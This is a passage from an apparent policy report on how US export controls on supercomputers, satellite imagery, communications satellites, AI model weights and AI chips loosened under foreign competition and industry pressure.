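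Commerce insisted it had carried out a thorough review. The State Department admitted gaps in the report but argued that they didn't matter, because countries could link ordinary computers together to get the same computing power.

### Foreign machines or cheap processors

Foreign supercomputers had some influence on the controls at first. Japanese competition led to the 1984 agreement, and by 1990 there was pressure to revise it, partly because several European companies that it didn't bind seemed ready to enter the market.

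After that, the direct evidence for foreign competition is weak. In 1993 the Clinton administration wanted to raise the threshold to 2,000 Mtops, but Japan would accept only 1,500. If Japanese companies had been able to sell computers that American companies couldn't, Washington would not have had to talk Japan into looser rules. In 2002 the United States raised its threshold to 190,000 Mtops while the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement stayed at 28,000. The increase therefore gave American exporters an advantage over most foreign rivals. Japan sold no computers of this class to China, Russia or India in 2001, according to GAO.

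Computers made in the countries of concern did not determine the control threshold either. India built a 64-processor machine in 1992, and China and Russia had their own projects. But these computers increasingly relied on Western chips, and Goodman and colleagues found that ordinary American workstations with several processors had overtaken most of them. The workstations' performance had grown a hundredfold in three years.

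American manufacturers thus created much of the pressure to raise the threshold by improving their own cheaper products. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics in 1993, an employee asked him to raise the supercomputer threshold because her company's workstations exceeded it. In 1999 the government expected companies to sell tens of thousands of machines above 2,000 Mtops within months. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) gave "rapid technological advances in computing capability" as the reason for raising the threshold to 85,000 Mtops.

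It is less clear how much clusters (groups of ordinary computers linked by a network) helped make the control useless. They are almost impossible to control, since every part is on general sale. They work well when a task splits into pieces that computers can solve separately. But the networks of 1995 were ten to a hundred times worse than the connections inside a supercomputer, so clusters were poor at tasks whose parts constantly exchange data. Goodman and colleagues therefore refused to use clusters to set the lower bound. The Defense Department also concluded in an October 2001 analysis that clusters were not equivalent to single machines. Months later, the administration raised the threshold on the assumption that they were.

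Cheap processors therefore did more than foreign computers to raise the threshold, mostly by making single computers faster and partly by making clusters possible. Foreign competition mattered more as an argument for raising it. Before the 2002 increase, industry representatives warned the Defense Department that foreign companies would capture the market in China unless the threshold rose. But in 2001 exporters had applied for only 16 licences for computers above the old limit of 85,000 Mtops. The government approved all but one, and six of the approved licences were for sales to China.

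### Satellite images

The rule for satellite images depends much more directly on what others sell. An American company needs a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Commerce Department, to operate a private satellite that takes pictures of the Earth. In 2019 NOAA proposed classifying satellite systems as high-risk or low-risk. After companies objected, its final rule of May 2020 classified them mainly by whether customers could already buy comparable images.

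- Tier 1 covers systems whose images are substantially the same as those available from suppliers without an American licence, such as foreign companies. They face the fewest conditions.
- Tier 2 covers systems whose images are comparable only to those from other American licence-holders. The government can order these operators to limit their imaging temporarily, for example during a military operation.
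- Tier 3 covers systems that can produce images nobody else sells. The government can also impose temporary conditions designed for the particular system.

Suppose an American company plans a satellite whose images show details half a metre across. If a French company already sells similar images of the same places, the American system belongs in Tier 1, because customers would just buy from the French company if the US government ordered the American one to stop taking pictures. If the only other supplier is also American, the system belongs in Tier 2, because the government can give both companies the same order. A new foreign satellite can later move a system into a less restricted tier.

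Officials still have to decide what counts as "substantially the same". They can't compare resolution alone, because a customer may care more about how often a satellite passes overhead or whether it can see through cloud. But the test tracks the government's concern more closely than Mtops did, because it compares what customers receive rather than the hardware that produces it.

The rule also makes the special conditions in Tier 3 expire after a year unless the government extends them, to a maximum of three years. In August 2023, about three years after the rule took effect, NOAA removed 39 temporary conditions from Tier 3 licences. It dropped restrictions on photographing other objects in space and on imaging the same place in quick succession, along with the temporary conditions on an important type of radar imaging. It also cut the area covered by certain global imaging restrictions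 to less than 1% of the Earth's surface.

Foreign competition helps explain why the United States adopted this system, but it may not explain the 2023 relaxation. If foreign suppliers had begun selling comparable images, NOAA could have moved the satellites to Tier 1. Instead, it dropped conditions on satellites that were still in Tier 3, and the timing suggests the three-year limit mattered at least as much as foreign competition.

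An older restriction shows that a limit tied to foreign products can lag behind them. Under a 1996 law, American companies can sell satellite images of Israel only if the images are no more detailed than those available commercially elsewhere. NOAA set that limit at two metres for about two decades. Images from French satellites were on sale at about half a metre from 2012, but the limit stayed the same until 2020, when NOAA changed it to 0.4 metres after an official finding.

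### The line for model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, listed as 4E091, came closest to loosening automatically. It set a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ training operations but also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the largest open-weight model.

If W is the number of operations used to train the largest open-weight model, a closed model needed a licence only if its own training exceeded roughly

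max(10²⁶, W).

In this example with invented figures, three American companies have closed models: Alder, trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations; Birch, with 1.5 × 10²⁶; and Cedar, with 8 × 10²⁵. The largest open-weight model was trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, so the threshold is 10²⁶. The companies need licences to export Alder or Birch, but not Cedar.

A Chinese developer then publishes a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The threshold rises to that figure, so Birch no longer needs a licence, although Alder still does. This happens without Commerce issuing a new regulation or considering whether Birch is dangerous. If the Chinese model had been trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would not have moved, even if the model was better than Alder.

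Training operations had a problem similar to that of Mtops. They measure the effort that went into a model, whereas a government mainly cares about what the model can do. In the example, Birch could be much better at hacking than the Chinese model that freed it from control. Foreign developers also don't have to disclose how much computing power they used, so an American company might have to rely on an outside estimate to know whether it needed a licence.

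An American open-weight model could also have raised the threshold. When BIS issued the rule, one of the largest open-weight models was Meta's Llama 3.1, trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. As with supercomputers, American products could have made an American control obsolete. A company could even have freed its better closed models from the control by publishing a large but mediocre one, although training it would have been expensive.

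In the supercomputer framework's terms, the exemption was meant to keep the threshold above L, the level of the models that anyone could download. The rule had no equivalent of A, which would have required officials to identify a dangerous task and test which models could do it. Such a test would have left no defensible threshold for the exploit code that alarmed officials in June 2026, because the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could already write it. There was still a gap between downloadable models and the best closed models on the most serious attacks on Chrome, which Kimi K3 failed to produce.

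### DeepSeek's R1 and the withdrawal

The mechanism never operated, because Commerce decided in May 2025 not to enforce the rule, just before companies had to comply. Commerce complained that the rule would stifle innovation, place new burdens on companies and give dozens of countries second-tier status. These complaints applied mainly to the limits on chips, which affected many sales at once, whereas the control on weights probably covered no existing model.

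DeepSeek released R1 and published its weights on 20 January 2025, a week after BIS announced the rule. President Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry. The release of a strong Chinese open-weight model does not by itself show that the control on weights was pointless.

But R1 would not have changed the control. DeepSeek built it on a model with 37 billion active parameters, which it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token:

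6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴.

That is about a thirtieth of 10²⁶. R1's additional training would have had to be enormous to close the gap. The model that did most to convince people that China was catching up therefore used far too little training compute to raise the rule's threshold.

R1 also had no clear effect on the wider argument about the rule. Some people thought it showed that export controls had failed, while others, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought it made chip controls more important. Nvidia had opposed the rule before R1 came out. Microsoft objected that the rule would push other countries towards Chinese suppliers, but its worry was about customers for American data centres and didn't depend on R1.

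R1 therefore probably had little to do with the withdrawal of the control on weights. It may have made the new administration more receptive to arguments about competition, but the administration had enough other reasons to abandon its predecessor's rule. The control on weights seems to have been withdrawn mostly because it was part of a regulation whose chip limits had powerful opponents.

### Automatic and discretionary relaxation

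An automatic rule is more predictable for a company deciding whether to build a data centre abroad. Under 4E091, the company could have worked out in advance how its licence requirements would change when a rival published a larger model, provided it knew how much computing power the rival had used. With the supercomputer rules, it had to guess when the President would next raise the threshold.

Lobbying also tends to work when officials have discretion over when to raise a threshold. Goodman and colleagues observed that the government delayed reviews until industry was thoroughly discontented. The 2002 increase began with a letter from a coalition of computer companies. An automatic rule gives companies less reason to lobby for each increase, although they would presumably lobby harder over how the rule is written.

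The drawback is that a foreign developer's release can decide domestic policy. In the example, the Chinese developer freed Birch from control without anyone in Washington agreeing that this was safe. The company doesn't have to send Birch's weights to China, but the government can no longer refuse permission. The largest open-weight model can only be replaced by a larger one, so the threshold would never fall, even if researchers discovered that models below it were more dangerous than anyone had thought.

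An automatic rule can also adjust too slowly if it is tied to the wrong measure. The threshold for weights would have stayed the same however well R1 performed. Officials with discretion could at least have considered whether R1 made some American restriction pointless.

Similar proposals now exist for AI chips. Asia Society describes growing interest in a sliding scale based on performance, because fixed technical thresholds soon lag behind the market. A sliding scale would let sales grow as technology advances while still restricting the most advanced products.

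For models, a compromise would be to tie the control threshold to tests of dangerous abilities and give officials a short period to object before it rises. The British and American testing institutes published preliminary results on Kimi K3's hacking abilities a week after its launch, so the tests need not take long. If officials did not object in time, the control would loosen, much as conditions on satellites expire unless the government extends them. Officials could still keep controls on a dangerous American model when its foreign rival was large but mediocre.

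## Lost customers: communications satellites and users who switch to open models

Companies can lose customers because of a control even if the government approves almost every sale. According to the commercial argument against access limits, buyers who can't rely on an American product turn to a foreign one, American companies lose revenue and influence, and the government eventually loosens the limits. Buyers of communications satellites did turn to foreign products, but the government took about fifteen years to loosen its controls. Many AI users switched to Chinese open-weight models in 2026, but the switching began months before the June controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and price seems to have been the main reason.

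### Satellites on the munitions list

In 1996 the United States moved commercial communications satellites from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's looser controls. After a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite failed, engineers from the American companies Loral and Hughes reviewed China's investigation. The Defense Department concluded that the engineers had very likely led China to the true cause of the failure. In 1998 Congress passed a law that put satellites and their parts back on the munitions list from 15 March 1999, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), which is based on a Commerce Department survey of 202 space businesses.

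Congress also took away the President's power to move satellites and related items again. They became the only products with civilian uses that the law required officials to treat as weapons, as the Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) points out.

American manufacturers now needed approval under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) at every stage from marketing to returns. The rules also applied to foreign satellites containing American parts. For example, a French company that put $10 million of American parts into a $200 million satellite would have needed Washington's permission to sell it to Brazil. Under Commerce's ordinary rules it would not have needed permission, because the controlled parts made up less than 25% of the satellite's value. The easiest way for foreign manufacturers to avoid the requirement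 was to buy parts from non-American suppliers.

The French company Alcatel Space began marketing "ITAR-free" satellites in 2002, according to *The Myth of ITAR-Free*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Some American companies said in the Commerce survey that the European Space Agency was directing European manufacturers to suppliers outside the United States. The agency also paid to develop competing products, partly to avoid ITAR and partly to build up European industry.

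Licensing delays did more damage than refusals. The State Department denied less than 1% of licence applications between 2003 and 2006, yet companies reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales, mainly because processing took so long. The reported loss equals about a sixth of the foreign sales they made in those years. The companies wanted looser rules, so they had a reason to blame ITAR for sales they might have lost anyway.

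The Space Review's 2006 essay *The effects of export control on the space industry* reports that Arabsat ordered two satellites from Europe's Astrium in 2003 instead of from Lockheed Martin, its usual supplier, mainly because it feared that American export rules would delay delivery. Telesat Canada also turned to Astrium because it was tired of ITAR paperwork. Chinese operators stopped buying any satellites subject to the American rules. Congress had meant the rules to keep technology from China, but they also drove away a customer in Canada, a close American ally.

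### How much market share the controls cost

American manufacturers clearly lost market share after 1999, but estimates of the loss vary widely. *Satellite Export Control Rules must be updated*, a press release from the aerospace industry's trade association, AIA, gives the largest estimate.

| Source and measure | Earlier US share | Later US share | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIA, commercial satellites | 73% (before the 1998 law) | 27% (after it) | 46 |
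| The Space Review, commercial satellite manufacturing | 83% (before 1999) | 50% (by 2006) | 33 |
| Air Force Research Laboratory, revenue from all satellites | 63% (1996–98) | 42% (2002–06) | 21 |
| Air Force Research Laboratory, commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–98) | 65% (2002–06) | 19 |
| Air Force Research Laboratory, the same in geosynchronous orbit only | 72% (1994–98) | 62% (2002–06) | 10 |

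The last two rows show how much the fall in the American share depends on which satellites are counted. In the late 1990s American companies built most of the satellites for Iridium and Globalstar, two large networks in low orbit. Once those networks were complete, the American share would have fallen under any export policy. The last row excludes them by counting only the large, expensive satellites that keep pace with the Earth's rotation, which removes nearly half of the 19-point fall.

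The controls may not explain all of the remaining ten points either. Customers usually order a satellite two or three years before its launch, so many of those launched between 1999 and 2001 had been ordered before the rules changed. The American share of geosynchronous satellites had already dropped from 72% to 66% over those years. The State Department had also controlled communications satellites in 1994 and 1995, when American companies dominated the market. Munitions controls therefore did less harm when customers had fewer good alternatives.

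European governments supported their own manufacturers, and many satellite operators were partly state-owned, so politics influenced their purchases. The telecommunications industry also went through a severe downturn, but this explains a lower American share only if it hit American manufacturers harder than others, which it did according to The Space Review. American rocket companies' share of commercial launches halved over roughly the same period, which the Air Force Research Laboratory attributes mainly to price and to the completion of the low-orbit networks.

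The controls probably reduced American manufacturers' market share by a few percentage points, a much smaller loss than in the industry's figures. But these shares count only whole satellites, so they leave out the American suppliers whose parts European manufacturers replaced. The laboratory found that the rules were a much heavier burden for smaller suppliers than for the large manufacturers.

### Fifteen years to relief

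Efforts in Congress to loosen the satellite controls failed in 2000, 2001 and 2004. In its 2006 space policy, the White House told officials to look favourably on exports of items already available abroad, but the 1998 law still classified every commercial satellite as a munition. Young (2009), who co-chaired a CSIS working group on the space industry, told a House committee that the controls had not prevented foreign countries from developing space technology and had sometimes encouraged them to do so, giving India's space programme as an example.

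Congress asked the Defense and State Departments to assess the risks of relaxing the controls. In their final report, published in 2012, the departments saw no security benefit in controlling widely available satellites more strictly than other countries did. Strict rules also reduced what the US government knew, because foreign manufacturers that stopped buying American parts no longer had to tell it where their satellites were going. In 2011 the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 licence applications for satellite parts going to 36 friendly countries and approved 95.7% of them without conditions. Only 0.3% were denied or returned to the applicant for lack of information.

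In the defence act for 2013, Congress restored the power to reclassify satellites. The State and Commerce Departments published new rules on 13 May 2014 that moved most commercial satellites and their parts to Commerce. According to a presentation by Kevin Wolf of the Commerce Department, most of the changes took effect on 10 November. That was more than fifteen and a half years after the controls began.

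Foreign competition contributed to the change, since the departments cited foreign availability and the harm to American companies as reasons for it. But it doesn't explain the timing, because the government's own study had documented the lost market share in 2007. Congress was probably a bigger reason for the delay. The President could not loosen the controls alone, and members of Congress had good reason to avoid voting for looser controls on technology that had already helped China. The industry could also survive without reform, because exports made up only 6% to 10.5% of surveyed companies' space sales between 2003 and 2006, and domestic sales were growing quickly.

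The reform also kept China shut out. The 25% allowance for American parts became zero for satellites going there, so a European satellite containing a single American connector designed for satellites still needed a licence, which the US government would normally refuse. The reform eased controls for allies, and the government later eased them further. In October 2024 it dropped controls on certain spacecraft going to Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, and removed licence requirements on certain parts going to more than 30 allies, according to Friedman, McAllister and colleagues (2024).

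European manufacturers' independence from American parts proved fragile. Thales Alenia Space, Alcatel Space's successor, had used parts from the American supplier Aeroflex in satellites that it marketed as free of restricted American technology, SpaceNews reported. Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million over parts it had exported without proper licences. The State Department then added more components to the munitions list while loosening the rules for others. Thales Alenia Space could no longer launch its existing design on Chinese rockets, according to SpaceNews, and it gave up the "ITAR-free" line. The United States had made a foreign substitute harder to sell during a reform meant to help American companies compete.

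An open-weight AI model is a more secure substitute, because Washington can't disable the copies that customers have already downloaded.

### Model use before and after 12 June

The most widely quoted evidence that AI customers left American companies comes from OpenRouter, a platform that lets developers send requests to many companies' models. In an article on how the June restrictions had increased interest in open models, Dawn reported that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on the platform fell from 55% in January 2026 to 33% in June.

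That fall cannot show what effect the restrictions had. If the three companies' share had fallen steadily from January to the end of June, it would have dropped about two of the 22 points during the 18 days of the controls even if the government had done nothing. The combined figure also includes Google and OpenAI, which the order to Anthropic didn't cover.

Chinese models were also gaining well before June. They averaged 11% of OpenRouter's traffic in 2025 but stayed above 30% every week from 8 February, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter as cost*, which cites CNBC. They overtook American models in the week to 8 March, as City News Service's *Shanghai AI Models Surge in Global Popularity* (2026) reported. By 22 November, they had led for 30 consecutive weeks, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter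 for 30th* (2026), so the run began in the week ending 3 May.

An analyst would need weekly usage figures for each company to isolate the order's effect. If Anthropic's usage fell below its earlier trend just after 12 June and Google's did not, the order would be a likely cause.

Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) comes closer to such a test because it gives monthly figures from a similar platform. Open-weight models rose from 11% of the platform's traffic in April to 29% in June. Between May and June, Anthropic's share of spending fell from 65% to 61%, roughly its April level, while OpenAI's rose from 13.3% to 16.1%. If the shutdown did move spending away from Anthropic, much of it may have gone to OpenAI, another American company.

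Fable 5 was popular during its four days on the market. By the time Anthropic withdrew it, Vercel's customers were sending it 22 requests for every 100 they sent to Opus 4.8. But Anthropic still sold the older Opus 4.8, so customers who lost Fable 5 could return to that model instead of switching to a foreign one.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 became available on Vercel on 16 June, and its daily traffic grew about fiftyfold by the end of the month. That growth could be a response to the shutdown, or it could be the usual rapid rise of a successful new model from almost no traffic. The model's arrival on Vercel and the shutdown were four days apart, so monthly figures can't separate their effects.

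Chinese models kept their lead on OpenRouter after Fable 5 returned on 1 July. In the week of 7–13 September, they handled 61.2 trillion tokens and American models handled 21.8 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter for* (2026). If the shutdown had caused most of the switching, some customers would probably have come back once it ended. A permanent loss of trust in American supply could also have kept customers away, but it can't explain a lead that began in May.

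### Who uses OpenRouter

OpenRouter counts only requests that pass through its own platform. Its figures exclude consumer apps such as ChatGPT and requests that customers send directly to a developer or through a cloud company. A bank that uses Claude through Amazon, for example, would not appear. OpenRouter's customers have also chosen a service that makes it easy to change models, so they probably switch more readily than the average business.

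But OpenRouter's figures also miss companies that download GLM-5.2 and run it on their own servers. A shutdown should encourage this kind of switching most, because a company with its own copy is safe from the next shutdown. The figures could therefore overstate the overall move to Chinese models while understating the response to unreliable access.

A company can lose market share without losing customers or usage. OpenRouter's weekly traffic grew from about 7 trillion tokens in late November 2025 to 127 trillion in September 2026, so a company whose share halved over that period would have handled about nine times as many tokens at the end as at the start. CodeSOTA (2026) found that Google's and Anthropic's traffic had grown several-fold in the year to April, even though their shares had fallen by half or more.

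Revenue matters more than tokens for the commercial argument. OhmyNews' *오픈AI와 구글의 굴욕, 미국은 앤트로픽만 남았다* (2026), a Korean article from July, reports that Anthropic handled only 12% to 13% of OpenRouter's tokens but received more than half of the spending. On Vercel's platform, the top four American companies received 95% of the spending in June. Customers sent large amounts of routine work to cheap models but still paid American companies for work where mistakes were expensive. American companies may have lost potential growth, but these figures don't show a collapse in revenue that would force a government to act.

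### Price and control

Price explains much of the switching. Chinese open models cost 60% to 90% less on OpenRouter, according to an employee of the platform. Lindy, an AI start-up, moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive said this saved millions of dollars. OhmyNews reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase halved its AI costs by making GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7 the default models for its engineers.

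Lifting an access limit would not bring these customers back, because they left for lower prices and the limit had not caused the price difference. An American company would have to offer cheaper models or ones good enough to justify a higher price.

Some customers also want control over their own systems. They can adapt an open-weight model to their needs and run it without sending data to its developer, which removes one of the main worries about using Chinese models. They might have chosen an open model even if Washington had never restricted a closed one. But this motive is hard to separate from fear of a shutdown, because part of the appeal of running a model yourself is that nobody can take it away. The June order gave companies that already wanted control another reason to run their own models.

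Customers who spoke publicly about the shutdown said it had affected them. Haitham Mengad, who co-founded a music start-up, told reporters that losing Fable 5 made him see open models as an alternative. Oren Michels, the chief executive of Barndoor AI, said that depending on one frontier model made a product much less reliable. He also said companies had stopped buying from a single AI supplier, which suggests they were adding alternatives more than abandoning American models. A company that already has a second model working can switch more quickly, so American developers might lose more business in another shutdown than in the first.

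### Allied governments as customers

An allied government can pay for a new supplier as well as switch to an existing one. The European Space Agency paid for new suppliers of satellite parts, and those suppliers remained after American rules changed. In June 2026, Canada and Europe warned against relying on American technology, but the warnings committed them to little. Contracts with domestic suppliers or money for new models would be stronger evidence that the shutdown had changed allied policy, especially if governments had decided on them after 12 June. The timing matters because Europe already had reasons to want its own AI before Washington cut off Fable 5, just as it had wanted its own space industry before 1999.

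When an ally builds an alternative, the United States loses some control over how the technology is used, as well as sales. American companies can refuse dangerous requests to their closed models and report misuse to the US government, but they can't do either when a foreign government runs a Chinese or European model on its own computers.

The June controls ended long before anyone could measure such losses, so if commercial damage influenced Lutnick's decision to lift them, he was responding to complaints and predictions. He could also end the restriction with a letter, a power presidents lacked for most of the satellite dispute.

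## Selling to a rival's market to slow its industry: AI chips for China

In 2025, Trump administration officials argued that selling China some American AI chips would hold back its industry by keeping Chinese developers dependent on American technology and taking customers from chipmakers such as Huawei. The administration used this argument when it loosened controls on two Nvidia chips, the H20 and the more powerful H200. China's government then blocked most of the sales, so the policy probably did little to slow Chinese chipmaking.

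### The dependence argument

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the fullest public version of the argument in a CNBC interview on 15 July 2025. He said China was "more than capable of building their own" chips, so the United States should stay "one step ahead of what they can build", Quartz reported. The aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack", meaning American chips and their software.

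The dependence argument assumes that the rival has no equivalent of the restricted product yet but would develop one sooner if it couldn't buy abroad. The foreign-availability argument holds that a control is pointless because the rival already has an equivalent. The two are hard to combine. If Huawei's chips are as good as Nvidia's, selling Nvidia's does little harm, but Chinese companies have little reason to depend on them. If Huawei's are much worse, Chinese companies will want Nvidia's, but every sale gives China computing power that it couldn't get at home.

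The dependence argument has five premises, and evidence could show each of them to be false.

| Premise | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|
| Chinese companies buy American chips instead of Chinese ones | Chinese chipmakers sell everything they can produce anyway |
| Chinese chipmakers need the lost revenue to improve | Their government pays for development or guarantees them customers |
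| Developers who rely on Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch | They move their work to Chinese chips without much trouble |
| Beijing lets its companies buy | It blocks or rations imports |
| Slowing Chinese chipmakers matters more than the computing power China gains | Chinese AI companies use the chips to build models they couldn't otherwise have built for years |

The first premise depends on quantities. Suppose Chinese companies want 3 million chips and Chinese factories can make 1 million. If the United States sells China another million, the factories still sell everything they make, and China has twice as many chips. American sales start to take customers from Chinese factories only when they exceed 2 million. In general, if companies want N chips, domestic factories can supply S and the United States sells M, Chinese chipmakers lose

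max(0, S + M − N)

sales, assuming that the chips are interchangeable and buyers prefer American ones. A small export programme therefore adds to China's computing power without taking sales from Huawei, though it may force Huawei to lower its prices. A large one can take sales away, but it also gives China far more computing power.

### The H20 in 2025

Nvidia announced the H20 in November 2023, after the United States restricted the chips Nvidia had been selling to China. The H20 is a weakened version of Nvidia's H100, designed mainly for inference, which means running models that are already trained. In April 2025 the administration began requiring a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said this had "effectively closed" the Chinese market, and the company said it could otherwise have sold $8 billion worth of H20s in one quarter, according to Newsio's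 *Commerce Secretary Lutnick says China is only getting Nvidia's 4th best AI* (2025).

The administration reversed its decision in July, days after Huang met President Trump. In August BIS approved sales of the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 on terms that gave the government 15% of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) noted that this arrangement might conflict with the Constitution's ban on export taxes and with a law that stops BIS from charging for licences.

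John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), opposed the sales but accepted part of Lutnick's reasoning. In a July letter (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025), he proposed allowing chips slightly better than those China could make itself, a standard that would rise as Chinese chips improved. Lutnick also wanted to stay one step ahead, so they disagreed mainly about how far Chinese chipmakers had come.

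Moolenaar thought the H20 was far ahead of anything Huawei could produce in quantity. He cited an estimate by Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025. He argued that with so few Huawei chips available, refusing to sell H20s was unlikely to move Chinese demand to domestic suppliers. He also wrote that H20s had helped DeepSeek develop R1.

Lutnick's explanation of the policy helped undermine it. Chinese leaders found his remark about addiction "insulting", and Beijing told companies to stop ordering the H20, according to OODA Loop's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Beijing's stated reason was security. Nvidia stopped producing the chip, and about 700,000 sat idle, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*.

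### Huawei and the H200 decision

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25%. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Trump said the sales would help American companies stay ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips, according to a Reuters story in Newsmax, *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025).

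Competition from Huawei reportedly influenced the decision directly. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) cites a person familiar with the deliberations, who said that Trump saw less risk in the sale because Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance. Officials had considered options ranging from selling China no AI chips to flooding its market with them to overwhelm Huawei.

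The officials focused on CloudMatrix 384, a system that links 384 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. They concluded that it performed as well as the NVL72, which links 72 of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips. They also expected Huawei to be able to make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026.

Critics disputed the performance claim. The 910C has a processing score of 12,032 on the measure used in US export rules, compared with 15,840 for the H200, according to *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*, a Reuters explainer. The Council on Foreign Relations cited DeepSeek researchers' finding that the 910C performed only 60% as well as Nvidia's older H100. Huawei did not plan to release a chip close to the H200 until the end of 2027, according to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

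ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, replied in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) that critics made too much of comparisons between single chips, because Huawei competes by linking many weaker ones. That is fair, but it makes the number of chips more important, since CloudMatrix needs more than five times as many as the Nvidia system. Huawei could build about 1,560 CloudMatrix systems with 600,000 chips and about 7,800 with 3 million.

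Estimates of Huawei's output differed widely. Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports* compared the officials' estimate of a "few million" with reports that Huawei was preparing to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026. Making 600,000 would be three times Kessler's estimate for 2025, and even 2 million would be ten times it. In December the House Select Committee on the CCP wrote to Lutnick again, questioning the assessments behind the decision. Two senior Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks, asked Commerce for its own estimates of how good Chinese chips were and how many China could make.

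### The rule of January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The bureau would now review applications to sell chips to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them, if the chips were no more powerful than about the level of the H200. The exporter had to certify that the sales would not delay American orders, and it could ship no more than half as many of a product to China as to American customers. An independent American laboratory had to test samples, and the buyer had to keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely.

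These conditions fit the dependence argument poorly. A government that wanted to take customers from Huawei would allow as many chip sales as it could, but the rule capped sales and put American buyers first. The rule looks more like a compromise with officials who worried about China's computing power.

The rule doesn't mention Huawei or any other foreign competitor. One of the regulations that BIS amended already allowed case-by-case review where an unrestricted foreign product performed the same function, but BIS added a separate provision for the H200 instead of using that one. It would have had to change other regulations either way, but with the separate provision it didn't have to show that Huawei's products were equivalent.

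Many members of Congress drew the opposite conclusion from competition with China. On 21 January the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 to advance a bill that would require licences for some AI chips and ban sales of the most powerful ones to countries of concern. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, opposed it, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

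### Approvals and shipments

Nvidia hoped to start shipping H200s by mid-February and expected initial orders to total 40,000 to 80,000 chips. By May, the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy them, but Nvidia had delivered no chips. The buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI*.

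On 14 July Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*). He also described the amount as a "very small quantity" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Kessler was defending the policy against members who thought it too loose, so he had reason to stress how little had gone to China, but reports from the Chinese side also describe small deliveries.

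Beijing's limits on imports were a bigger obstacle than American refusals. By 11 May BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to an Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast, *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). In November about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports, two people told Reuters. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

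Nvidia's accounts also suggest that deliveries were modest. The company sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter to 25 October. Reuters reported that an eight-chip H200 server cost more than $900,000 on China's unofficial market in late October, about three times its price a year earlier. At the earlier price, about $37,500 per chip, $2.4 billion would have bought about 64,000 chips. This estimate is rough because Nvidia's own prices may have been different. But the 600,000 chips reportedly stockpiled in Hong Kong would have cost more than $22 billion at that price, so if the reported figure is right, Nvidia had probably not yet booked most of them as sales.

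On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments and gave no reason. Huang had resigned the week before in a scandal over his relationship with a businesswoman whom the US government was investigating, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The Commerce Department had also just issued a rule to limit Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said no further limits on sales of the older chips were needed, so the looser licensing policy remained in place even though Nvidia was no longer using it.

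### Whether sales slowed Chinese chipmakers

Too few H200s reached China for anyone to tell what large sales would have done. But the small sales appear to have taken little business from Chinese chipmakers. Buyers probably would not have paid three times the previous year's price on the unofficial market if enough comparable chips had been available.

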